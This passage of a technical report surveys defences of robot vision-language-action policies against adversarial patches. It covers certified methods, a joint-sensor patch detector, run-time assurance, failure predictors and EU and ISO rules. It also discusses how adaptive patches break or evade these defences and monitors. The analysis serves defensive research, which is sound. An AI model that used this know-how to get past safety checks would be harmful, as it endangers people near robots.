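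Bunzel also compared robust models with ordinary ones for image classification in general. The table gives the average accuracy the robust models lost on unaltered images, in percentage points.

| Images and attack budget | Robust models | All robust models against the same or a similar design | Ten most robust models against the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 98 | 7.6 | 5.9 |
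| CIFAR-10, total length 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 38 | 17.5 | 21.2 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 30 | 8.5 | 13.1 |

CIFAR-100 has images of the same size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes instead of ten, and the loss in accuracy is more than twice as large. A robot that has to tell many similar objects apart may therefore lose more accuracy than the CIFAR-10 figures suggest. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and part of the loss may be avoidable, since larger training sets have reduced it on CIFAR-10.

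### Fine-tuning VLAs against patches

Training a whole VLA on attacked inputs would take a lot of compute, so some teams retrain only its vision encoder. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes a method that aims to make the new encoder's output, with or without a patch in view, match what the original encoder produced for the same scene without the patch. If training achieved this perfectly, the patch would have no effect on the rest of the policy.

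In November 2026, Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested this method in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* and asked whether a team must repeat it for every new task. They fine-tuned the encoder on one LIBERO suite and recorded how much each weight changed. They then added those changes to the encoder of another suite's policy, which had never trained on attacked images.

They also combined the changes from two suites, Spatial and Object. A plain average worked worse than the Spatial changes alone, perhaps because averaging also makes the changes smaller. If two sets of changes have the same overall size $r$ and the cosine of the angle between them is $c$, their average has size

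$$r\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}$$

Here $c$ was 0.094, so the average was about 74% of the original size, and Zhang and colleagues multiplied it by 1.35 to compensate. The table gives success rates for OpenVLA-OFT with a patch in both cameras. The original patches target the undefended policy, and the redesigned ones target each defended policy.

| Source of the encoder changes | Goal, original patches | Goal, redesigned patches | Long, original patches | Long, redesigned patches |
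|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 22.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Training on the suite itself | 96.2% | 85.4% | 85.2% | 43.8% |
| Spatial | 87.2% | 72.6% | 68.6% | 34.6% |
| Spatial and Object, rescaled | 95.4% | 81.2% | 79.4% | 46.6% |

In these tests, robustness learned on some tasks clearly protected others. The combined changes did almost as well as training on the suite itself, and success without a patch fell by less than one point. But the redesigned patches cut success on the Long suite by nearly half, even for the policy trained on it. They also used the same attack method as the training, so they are a fairly mild adaptive test.

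Zhang and colleagues removed nearly all the protection with a different attack, using patches that disrupt the encoder's attention, the mechanism that sets how strongly each part of the image influences the others. With the original OpenVLA, the fine-tuned policy succeeded in 60.4% of Goal trials against the kind of patch it had trained on, but in only 2.8% against the attention patches. A policy fine-tuned with another method, SARF, succeeded in 74.6% and 73.0% of trials, respectively. But SARF and the attention attack come from the same paper, so the 73.0% result doesn't show that SARF handles unfamiliar attacks.

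On a real arm running π0, the team tested four tasks with printed patches, with 100 trials per task in each condition. Average success was 68% without a patch and 20% with one. Success with a patch rose to 49% after fine-tuning on the same task and to 46% with changes taken from two other tasks. This is one of the larger physical tests of a defence, but it included no random patch, so the extra robustness may partly be a better tolerance of unfamiliar objects.

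### What randomised smoothing guarantees

A certificate is a proof that no change to a particular input, within a stated limit, alters a model's output. It holds even against attacks nobody has invented yet, so it avoids the problem Athalye and Tramèr exposed.

Randomised smoothing gives such a proof for a classifier of any design. It adds random noise from a bell curve to the image many times, classifies every noisy copy, and outputs the most common answer. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise in each value, $p_A$ the probability of the most common class, and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the answer stays the same for every change to the image shorter than

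$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ again converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma=0.25$, $p_A=0.99$ and $p_B=0.01$, this gives

$$R=0.125\times(2.33+2.33)\approx 0.58$$

The proof uses the classifier that would be easiest to mislead given those probabilities, which is one with a flat decision boundary at right angles to the change. Moving the image by 0.58 towards that boundary lowers the probability of the correct class from 99% to exactly 50%. With any other boundary, a move of the same size leaves the probability at 50% or higher. Nic Ford and others used the same calculation to estimate how close a network's errors are. Here it gives a guaranteed minimum distance, but only for the smoothed classifier.

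The guaranteed distance is very small for a robot's camera. Spread over the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour image, a change of length 0.58 is about four tenths of a brightness step per value. The usual budget of 8/255 allows a length of about 12. A patch that covers 5% of the image changes about 7,500 values, and if each changes by 0.5, the length is

$$0.5\times\sqrt{0.05\times150{,}528}\approx 43$$

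or 75 times the certified distance. To certify a change that long with the same class probabilities, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 19, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. No picture would survive that.

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet photographs against changes of length 0.5, with 67% accuracy on unaltered images. For changes of length 3, they certified 12%, with 44% accuracy on unaltered images.

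Smoothing is also slow because it has to estimate probabilities by sampling. Even if every noisy copy gets the same label, it takes about 690 copies to be 99.9% sure that that label's true probability is at least 99%. OpenVLA, at six frames a second, would need almost two minutes to process them one at a time. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to models that write text by sorting each answer into a fixed list, such as the commands of a service robot. It also finds that the number of samples can be cut by a factor of 100 to 1,000 with little loss.

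The noise added in smoothing can also worsen a policy's performance. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) covers policies that steer many agents to their destinations without collisions. Smoothing with noise of 0.10 lowered their success rate to about 65% even when there was no attack. The paper therefore recommends running the policies without smoothing, but the certificate doesn't apply to unsmoothed policies.

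### Certificates for patches

A certificate can cover patches if it limits the area of the change instead of its length. The best-known method, PatchCleanser, hides parts of the image behind blank squares called masks. Suppose a patch is 5 pixels wide and the masks start every 5 pixels. The patch then starts at most 4 pixels after one of the masks does, so if the masks are 9 pixels wide, that mask hides the whole patch. On a 32-by-32 image, 36 such masks are enough for one of them to hide the patch wherever it is.

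The method classifies the image under each mask. If the answers disagree, it tests each minority answer by adding every possible second mask, and accepts an answer that never changes. The final output is correct whatever the patch looks like if the network would label the clean image correctly under every single mask and every pair of masks, 666 combinations in all. One mask hides the patch completely, so the answer under that mask is correct and stays correct whatever second mask is added. If the patch causes a wrong answer under some other mask, adding the mask that hides the patch changes the answer to the correct one, so the method rejects the wrong answer.

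*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that PatchCleanser with a vision transformer certified 62.1% of ImageNet photographs against any patch covering 2% of the image. Accuracy on unaltered photographs was 83.9%, less than a percentage point below that of the same network without the defence. Larger patches require masks that hide more of the picture, and PatchCleanser certified almost nothing against patches 130 pixels wide, which cover about a third of a 224-by-224 image.

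Traffic signs are harder, because one mask can hide the number on a speed-limit sign. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that PatchCleanser, used with an ordinarily trained network, certified only 4.8% of signs against patches covering 2.4% of the image. Training the same network on masked signs raised this to 60.0%. With the defence running, accuracy on unaltered signs fell from 96.1% to 93.7%.

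Under an actual attack, the network trained on masked signs classified 85.7% of signs correctly with the defence. The attack targeted the undefended network, so a better attack might reduce that figure, but no patch of the stated size could bring it below 60.0%. All the patches were digital.

### A certificate for a robot's actions

Two slightly different movements can be equally good, so requiring a VLA to output exactly the same movement for every masked image is too strict. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) accepts an action chosen under one mask if adding any second mask changes it only slightly. It sets the allowed change separately for each pair of masks, relative to how much the action normally changes when there is no attack.

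The method guarantees that a certified action is close to one the policy would have chosen with the patch hidden, but the policy may choose badly when masks hide part of the scene. The guarantee extends to task success only if all such actions lead to success, which the method doesn't prove.

The certificate also depends on the tolerance. The team ran the policy on unattacked episodes, calculated the tolerance each would need to pass, and used roughly the median. At this setting, up to half of ordinary episodes can fail to get a certificate. A larger tolerance would reduce that share, but it would weaken the guarantee by allowing larger differences between actions.

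In simulation with patches, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 94% of episodes, all with a full certificate, meaning that every action was certified. π0.5 succeeded in 91% and had a full certificate in 77%. A tolerance set at the middle value should certify only about half of similar episodes, so the test episodes probably differed from those used to set it. On a real arm, π0.5 succeeded nine times out of ten with no patch, four times with a patch, and six times with the defence. Only three of those six successes had a full certificate, and ten trials are too few to estimate these rates reliably.

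The checks require a lot of computation. With 64 masks, as in one of the paper's comparisons, each decision takes between 66 and about 4,200 runs of the policy. At OpenVLA's original speed, 66 runs done one after another would take 11 seconds.

### Proving what a controller will do

Formal verification can prove a property for a whole set of inputs. The laser network that Lechner and colleagues trained with safety sets has such a guarantee. Their method, interval bound propagation, calculates layer by layer a lower and upper bound on each unit's value for all inputs in the set. If another movement always scores higher than "forward" within those bounds, no laser scan in the set can make the robot drive forward.

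The calculated limits are often too wide. Suppose two units output the same number $x$, between 0 and 1, and the next unit subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but the method tracks each unit separately and calculates a range from −1 to 1. These errors build up over the layers, so the proof usually fails unless the network was specially trained for it.

In the 2022 re-examination, Lechner and colleagues enlarged this controller from 360,000 to 5.7 million parameters. With the mildest guarantee, the largest version reached 78.7% accuracy, compared with 85.2% after ordinary training. None of the controllers trained with a guarantee reached the 80% that the team considers necessary for a physical robot.

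Exact methods, which find an attack whenever one exists, have been even harder to scale. According to Cohen and colleagues, no exact method had worked on a network with more than about 100,000 internal values by 2019. Verification tools have improved since, so 5.7 million parameters may no longer be the record for a verified controller. But OpenVLA has more than 1,000 times as many parameters, and its input image has nearly 300 times as many values as the laser scan. The guarantee also covers only the scan, so the robot can still drive into a glass door that the laser misses.

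### Checking the camera against the joints

Unlike an image classifier, a robot has joint sensors that measure where its arm is. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Xu and Li, November 2026) uses these measurements to detect patches. Wang, Xu and Li found that patches that work across many tasks tend to disturb how the vision encoder represents the arm. Some, such as the attack by Fu and colleagues, hide the real arm's features, while others, including some of the first patches against OpenVLA, create arm-like features at the patch.

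The detector first calculates from the joint readings, the arm's shape and the camera's position which squares of the image should contain the arm. It then compares the encoder's output for every square with typical outputs for arm and background, and gives each square $k$ a weight $\pi_k$ for how arm-like it is. The weights add up to 1. If $d_k$ is the distance from square $k$ to the nearest square where the arm should be, the warning score is

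$$D=\sqrt{\sum_k \pi_k\,d_k^2}$$

If 90% of the weight is on the real arm and 10% is on a patch eight squares away, the score is $\sqrt{0.1\times 64}\approx 2.5$ squares. If only 1% of the weight is off the arm, and by two squares, the score is 0.2 squares. When the score is too high, the defence finds the squares that contribute most to it, skips any where the arm should be, and blocks the others one by one until the score falls.

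Wang and colleagues tested the new check against eight attacks on OpenVLA and four on π0. They report the chance that it scores a randomly chosen attacked frame higher than a randomly chosen clean one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The averages ranged from 0.95 to nearly 1. Existing detectors did as well on some patches but much worse when the researchers added a picture of a second robot arm. On OpenVLA, the existing detectors scored 0.50 to 0.78 on that test, compared with 0.97 for the new check.

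Blocking the suspicious squares also restored much of the robot's performance. On the Spatial suite, OpenVLA succeeded in at most 6% of attacked episodes without the defence and 58% to 69% with it. Its success rate without an attack was 78%, which the defence hardly changed. A real arm told to put a toy duck in a bowl succeeded in 19 of 20 trials with no patch, 5 with a patch, and 16 with a patch and the defence.

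These scores don't give the rate of false alarms. A 30-second task at six frames a second has 180 frames, so a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of them would raise about two false alarms per task. False alarms do little harm if the response is to block a few squares, but they would be a nuisance if each one stopped the arm. The check kept working when the researchers changed the lighting and background. They didn't test moving the camera, which would make the arm appear in the wrong place and could set off a false alarm.

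The team also tried two adaptive attacks, designing patches either to disturb the arm's features as little as possible or to keep the warning score low. When the team gave little weight to evading detection, the patches still worked but the detector caught them. With a large weight, the patches became harder to detect but did little more harm than random noise.

This is a good sign, but both attacks modified the same older attack and targeted only OpenVLA on the Spatial suite. The defences that Tramèr's group broke had often passed similar tests. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that a patch designed for one task might change how the model perceives an object without affecting where it perceives the arm. An attacker could use this gap, because the detector would miss a patch that made the policy mistake soup for salad dressing but still see the arm in the right place.

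### What each defence covers

| Defence | Attack it covers | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | one simple attack, up to 8/255 per value | recognising gestures | 89.7% correct under attack |
| Fine-tuning the VLA's encoder | redesigned patches of the kind used in training | LIBERO Goal and Long | 85% and 44% success |
| Randomised smoothing | any change up to length 0.5 | ImageNet photographs | 49% certified |
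| PatchCleanser with masked training | any patch up to 2.4% of the image | traffic-sign photographs | 60% certified |
| CertVLA | any patch within a square of fixed size | LIBERO | 62% to 94% certified successes, depending on the policy |
| Interval bounds | any laser scan in the chosen sets | following a person | 5 of 7 scenarios with the mildest guarantee |
| Joint check | patches that disturb the arm's features | one real task | 16 of 20 successes |

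The proofs cover only small changes or small patches, and the defences with the best results on real robot arms have no proofs. No defence in the table has withstood a large patch from an independent, well-informed attacker on a real robot at normal speed. Most also do not protect against a moved camera or an unfamiliar room.

A team could still combine fine-tuning the encoder, which adds no delay, with the joint check, which doesn't depend on having trained against the right attack. An attacker would then need a patch that defeats the fine-tuned encoder without changing the arm's features. Nobody has yet tested that combination, and someone other than its builders should try to break it.

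## Whether the rest of the robot can contain a fallible component

Many safety engineers argue that a robot can be safe even if its network isn't reliable. They assume the network will sometimes be wrong, and they design the rest of the robot so that the network's mistakes can't injure anyone. This works well for hazards that the robot can measure without the network, such as its own speed, but much less well for hazards that only the network can recognise.

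### A simple controller that can overrule the network

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this rescue to introduce run-time assurance, in which a trusted mechanism checks commands while the machine is running and replaces dangerous ones.

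The mechanism works the same way whether the commands come from an unconscious pilot or from a network with billions of parameters. Engineers therefore don't have to verify it again each time they retrain the network. To build one for a robot arm, they would:

1. Write down the conditions that must always hold, for instance that the gripper never enters the space where a person stands.
2. Write a simple backup controller, such as one that brakes every joint, and verify it.
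3. Work out the safe set, which contains every state from which the backup controller can still keep those conditions.
4. Predict, many times a second, where the network's next command would take the arm. If the arm would stay in the safe set, the command goes through. Otherwise the backup controller takes over.

The safe set leaves out some states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything but no longer can avoid it. For a gripper that approaches a boundary at speed $v$, at distance $d$, with braking strength $b$, the state is safe if

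$$v^2\le 2\,b\,d$$

Moving at 1 metre per second and braking at 2 metres per second squared, the gripper needs 25 centimetres to stop. If the check ran only as often as OpenVLA, six times a second, the gripper could travel another 17 centimetres between checks. The check therefore has to run faster than the policy or keep a larger margin.

Fixed limits on speed, force and workspace make a fallible component easier to contain. Halving the speed cuts both the stopping distance and the energy of a collision to a quarter. A force limit stops the motors from pushing harder when the arm meets something unexpected, and a workspace limit keeps the arm inside a set area. The arm can enforce all of these with its joint and force sensors, without using a camera. If a patch made the policy swing the arm wildly, the limits would keep the swing slow, weak and within that area.

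### A formula that trusts its input

Switching to a backup controller is abrupt, and a control barrier function allows a smaller correction. Engineers choose a function $h(x)$ of the state $x$ that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of safety. They then allow only those commands $u$ for which

$$\dot h(x,u)\;\ge\;-\gamma\,h(x)$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ would change under the command, and $\gamma$ sets how quickly the robot may use up its margin. A small program replaces the network's command with the closest one that satisfies the formula.

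Let $h$ be the distance from the gripper to a person's hand minus 30 centimetres, and let $\gamma$ be 2 per second. At 80 centimetres, $h$ is 0.5 metres and the gripper may approach at up to 1 metre per second. At 40 centimetres the limit is 0.2 metres per second, and at 30 centimetres the gripper may not come any closer. If the hand stays still and the arm moves exactly as commanded, the gap never falls below 30 centimetres, whatever the network outputs.

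But suppose that the hand is 40 centimetres away and an attack makes the detector place it at 130. The program calculates a margin of 1 metre and allows 2 metres per second, ten times the safe speed. If the detector misses the hand, nothing slows the arm at all. Engineers can allow for an imprecise sensor by subtracting its largest possible error from $h$. With an error of up to 5 centimetres, the limit at 40 centimetres would drop to 0.1 metres per second. If an attacker can make the detector miss a person, however, there is no useful largest error to subtract.

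Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a laboratory for robot safety, object more generally that a robot needs a machine-readable description of the physical world to check a rule about it, and that producing one involves AI systems that are themselves unsafe. This is true of most rules about people and objects, but not of rules about the arm's own speed and position. A cruder way to protect people is to use a laser scanner that stops the arm when anything enters a marked zone, without having to recognise what has entered. However, the scanner will also stop the arm unnecessarily, for example when a cat enters, and it is little use for a robot whose job is to hand people things.

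Limits on movement also don't prevent harm that doesn't require speed or force. A slow, gentle arm can still bring a toddler a knife or pour bleach into a cup. Alt and colleagues argue that existing safety standards cover only harm that happens immediately on impact.

### When stopping is dangerous

A robot arm over a kitchen table can usually just brake, but an aeroplane can't, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest that its backup controller could fly it in circles through clear air. A walking robot that freezes mid-step may fall, a car that stops in a fast lane may get hit from behind, and an arm lifting a patient must not go limp.

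A design that switches to a backup controller is usually called Simplex. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) applies it to machines controlled by large pretrained models, and points out that the backup controller only has to keep the machine safe or make it safe again, so it doesn't need the model's abilities. But even that takes skill for a humanoid on a staircase, and skilled controllers are hard to verify.

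*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance verification with checks during operation. The machine accepts a new command only if the backup controller can supply a plan for reaching safety afterwards and that plan passes a check. It stores the last plan that passed and follows it if the next check fails. Because the machine never follows a plan that failed the check, the backup controller can also be a neural network. In one case study, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding even though the networks sometimes output unsafe commands. The checks still need accurate positions for the other aircraft.

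The robot also needs a rule for returning to normal operation. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) says that in the original Simplex design, the backup controller keeps control permanently once it takes over. The paper adds a way to return control to the network and retrain it. If control returns while the patch is still in view, the robot may switch back and forth between the two controllers.

An attacker who only wants a robot to stop could trigger its safety mechanism. Containment would then turn an attack that causes dangerous movement into one that causes a halt, which is an improvement except where stopping is itself dangerous.

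### Predicting that a policy will fail

A robot could also stop when its policy seems about to fail at the task. A failure detector monitors the policy's internal values or planned movements and raises an alarm when they resemble those that come before failures. Unlike the patch detectors, which check for signs of an attack, it checks for signs of failure from any cause.

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, trained such a detector on recordings of π0.5 and GR00T. They counted a detection only if the alarm came by the time the failure became apparent. The table gives the share of failures caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0% to 40% of successful runs. A detector that flagged runs at random as they started would score 20%.

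| Test | Practised tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, π0.5 | 75.1% | 47.9% |
| LIBERO, GR00T | 70.5% | 47.4% |
| LIBERO-X, with a whole type of skill left out of training | 67.8% | 39.0% |
| Real robot | 47.6% | 25.8% |

The detector was barely better than chance on unfamiliar tasks with a real robot. An earlier detector, *SAFE* (2025), scored 25.1% in the same test.

Podolinsky and colleagues also looked for alarm thresholds that would, with 90% confidence, meet targets for both the maximum rate of false alarms and the minimum rate of early detection. If their method can't certify a threshold for both targets, it gives none, which warns a team before the robot goes into service. It gave no threshold in 4 to 7 of 14 simulated runs, depending on the targets. Every certified threshold met both targets on practised tasks, but on unfamiliar tasks the false-alarm target held in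 only 40% to 86% of certified runs and the detection target in 57% to 90%.

A larger share of alarms are also false when failures are rare. Suppose a robot fails at 5% of its tasks, and a detector catches 70% of the failures but also raises an alarm in 15% of the successes. In 1,000 tasks it would catch 35 of the 50 failures and interrupt about 143 successful runs, so only about a fifth of its alarms would be real. The paper's guarantee that at least 58% to 71% of alarms are real, depending on the targets, assumes a higher failure rate.

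*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) uses two warning signs that don't require recordings of failures: how far the policy's internal values are from those in its training data, and whether the policy keeps changing its plan. With action chunking, a policy often predicts more movements than it carries out, so the detector can compare the unused part of the old plan with the new one. On six real tasks with π0.5, 63% to 96% of the alarms were correct, averaged over all detection rates. These figures also depend on how often the policy failed, since guessing would score the same as the failure rate.

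The detector can miss failures in which the policy behaves consistently, for example when it confidently ignores an instruction. The redirection attacks that Ye and colleagues tested might look just as consistent, because the robot smoothly completes the wrong task. Seligmann and colleagues warn that safety around people can't depend on their detector alone. Both detectors read internal values from the network under attack, so an adaptive attack might evade them. The published results come from unfamiliar tasks and changed scenes, not adaptive attacks.

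### Two detectors that fail together

Engineers often protect against an unreliable part by adding another. Suppose that each of two detectors misses a person once in 1,000 cases. If the misses are independent, both detectors miss the same person in

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000}\times\frac{1}{1{,}000}=\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

of cases. But if half the inputs that fool one detector also fool the other, both fail in

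$$\frac{1}{1{,}000}\times\frac{1}{2}=\frac{1}{2{,}000}$$

of cases, which is 500 times as often. The extra detector has then only halved the number of missed people. To bring the rate down to one in 100,000, at most 1% of the inputs that fool one detector could fool the other.

Two networks trained on similar photographs are likely to share some failures. Transfer experiments measure how often an input designed to fool one network also fools another, and in some of them a single patch disrupted several robot policies. Even a camera and a lidar can fail together if an attacker designs an object's shape to mislead both.

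The rate of one in 1,000 also describes ordinary cases, and an attacker doesn't pick inputs at random. A pattern that fools one detector would have an even chance of fooling the other. If an attacker had ten such patterns, each with an independent even chance, the probability that at least one fools both would be 99.9%.

A fallback can fail for the same reason as the component it backs up. If the backup controller locates people using the same camera, an adversarial patch that makes the network miss a person may also make the controller brake too late or steer into that person. A laser scanner with a fixed threshold, or a limit on motor force, is a better second check than another network that uses the same images.

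Showing that two checks rarely fail together also takes a lot of testing. To establish a joint failure rate below one in a million with 95% confidence, a team would need about three million representative cases without a joint failure. Hobbs and colleagues note that commercial aviation's standard for the most serious failures is one in a billion flight hours. Testing alone can't realistically show that, so engineers also have to argue from the design, for instance that the two checks share no sensor, power supply or training data.

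### What the rules require

European law now covers deliberate attackers, but none of the main rules specifies a test against designed inputs.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Attackers or only foreseeable conditions |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | applies to high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type | attackers included, but no set test |
| EU Machinery Regulation | adopted in 2023, with a start date in January 2027 | foreseeable malicious attempts included, but no set test |
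| ISO/PAS 8800, road vehicles | published in 2024, voluntary | mainly errors and faults in foreseeable conditions |
| ISO 10218, industrial robots | revised in 2025, voluntary | mainly foreseeable conditions, plus security threats that affect safety |

Article 15, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their behaviour, and explicitly mentions inputs designed to make a model err. It also accepts backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness, which leaves room for the engineers' approach. But it requires measures against such inputs only "where appropriate" and sets no perturbation budget or pass mark. Technical standards are supposed to supply the details. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published by then, and it covers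 quality management.

Article 15 won't apply directly to most robots. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. It also moved machinery into a group of products to which few of the AI Act's provisions apply directly. Cars were already in this group. For machinery, the European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French occupational safety body, expects that manufacturers won't in principle need a separate assessment under the AI Act. Surgical robots remain under the AI Act as medical devices, but a model first sold before August 2028 can stay on sale without meeting Article 15 unless its design changes significantly.

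The new machinery requirements will cover AI that is itself machinery or a safety component. The amended definition of a safety component includes any part whose failure endangers people. A manufacturer might therefore argue that its robot's learned policy isn't a safety component, because the rest of the robot keeps the policy's failures from endangering people. That argument would depend on how strong the evidence is that the rest of the robot does this.

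Where the risks call for it, the Machinery Regulation requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to create a hazard. The directive it replaces has no such requirement. Inspectors and courts will have to decide whether an attack with a printed patch is reasonably foreseeable, and each published attack makes it harder for a manufacturer to argue that it isn't.

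ISO/PAS 8800 covers unsafe behaviour caused by an AI component's own shortcomings and faults, while a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers vehicle security. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 added security requirements where they affect safety, but these mainly concern unauthorised access to the robot. In a sponsored Robot Report article, *The Missing Layer in Robot Safety Assurance* (2026), VicOne argues that conventional safety assessments may miss attacks in which every part still works as designed. VicOne has a commercial interest, but the objection is reasonable because a manufacturer could probably meet either ISO document without ever showing the robot's camera a pattern designed to mislead the robot.
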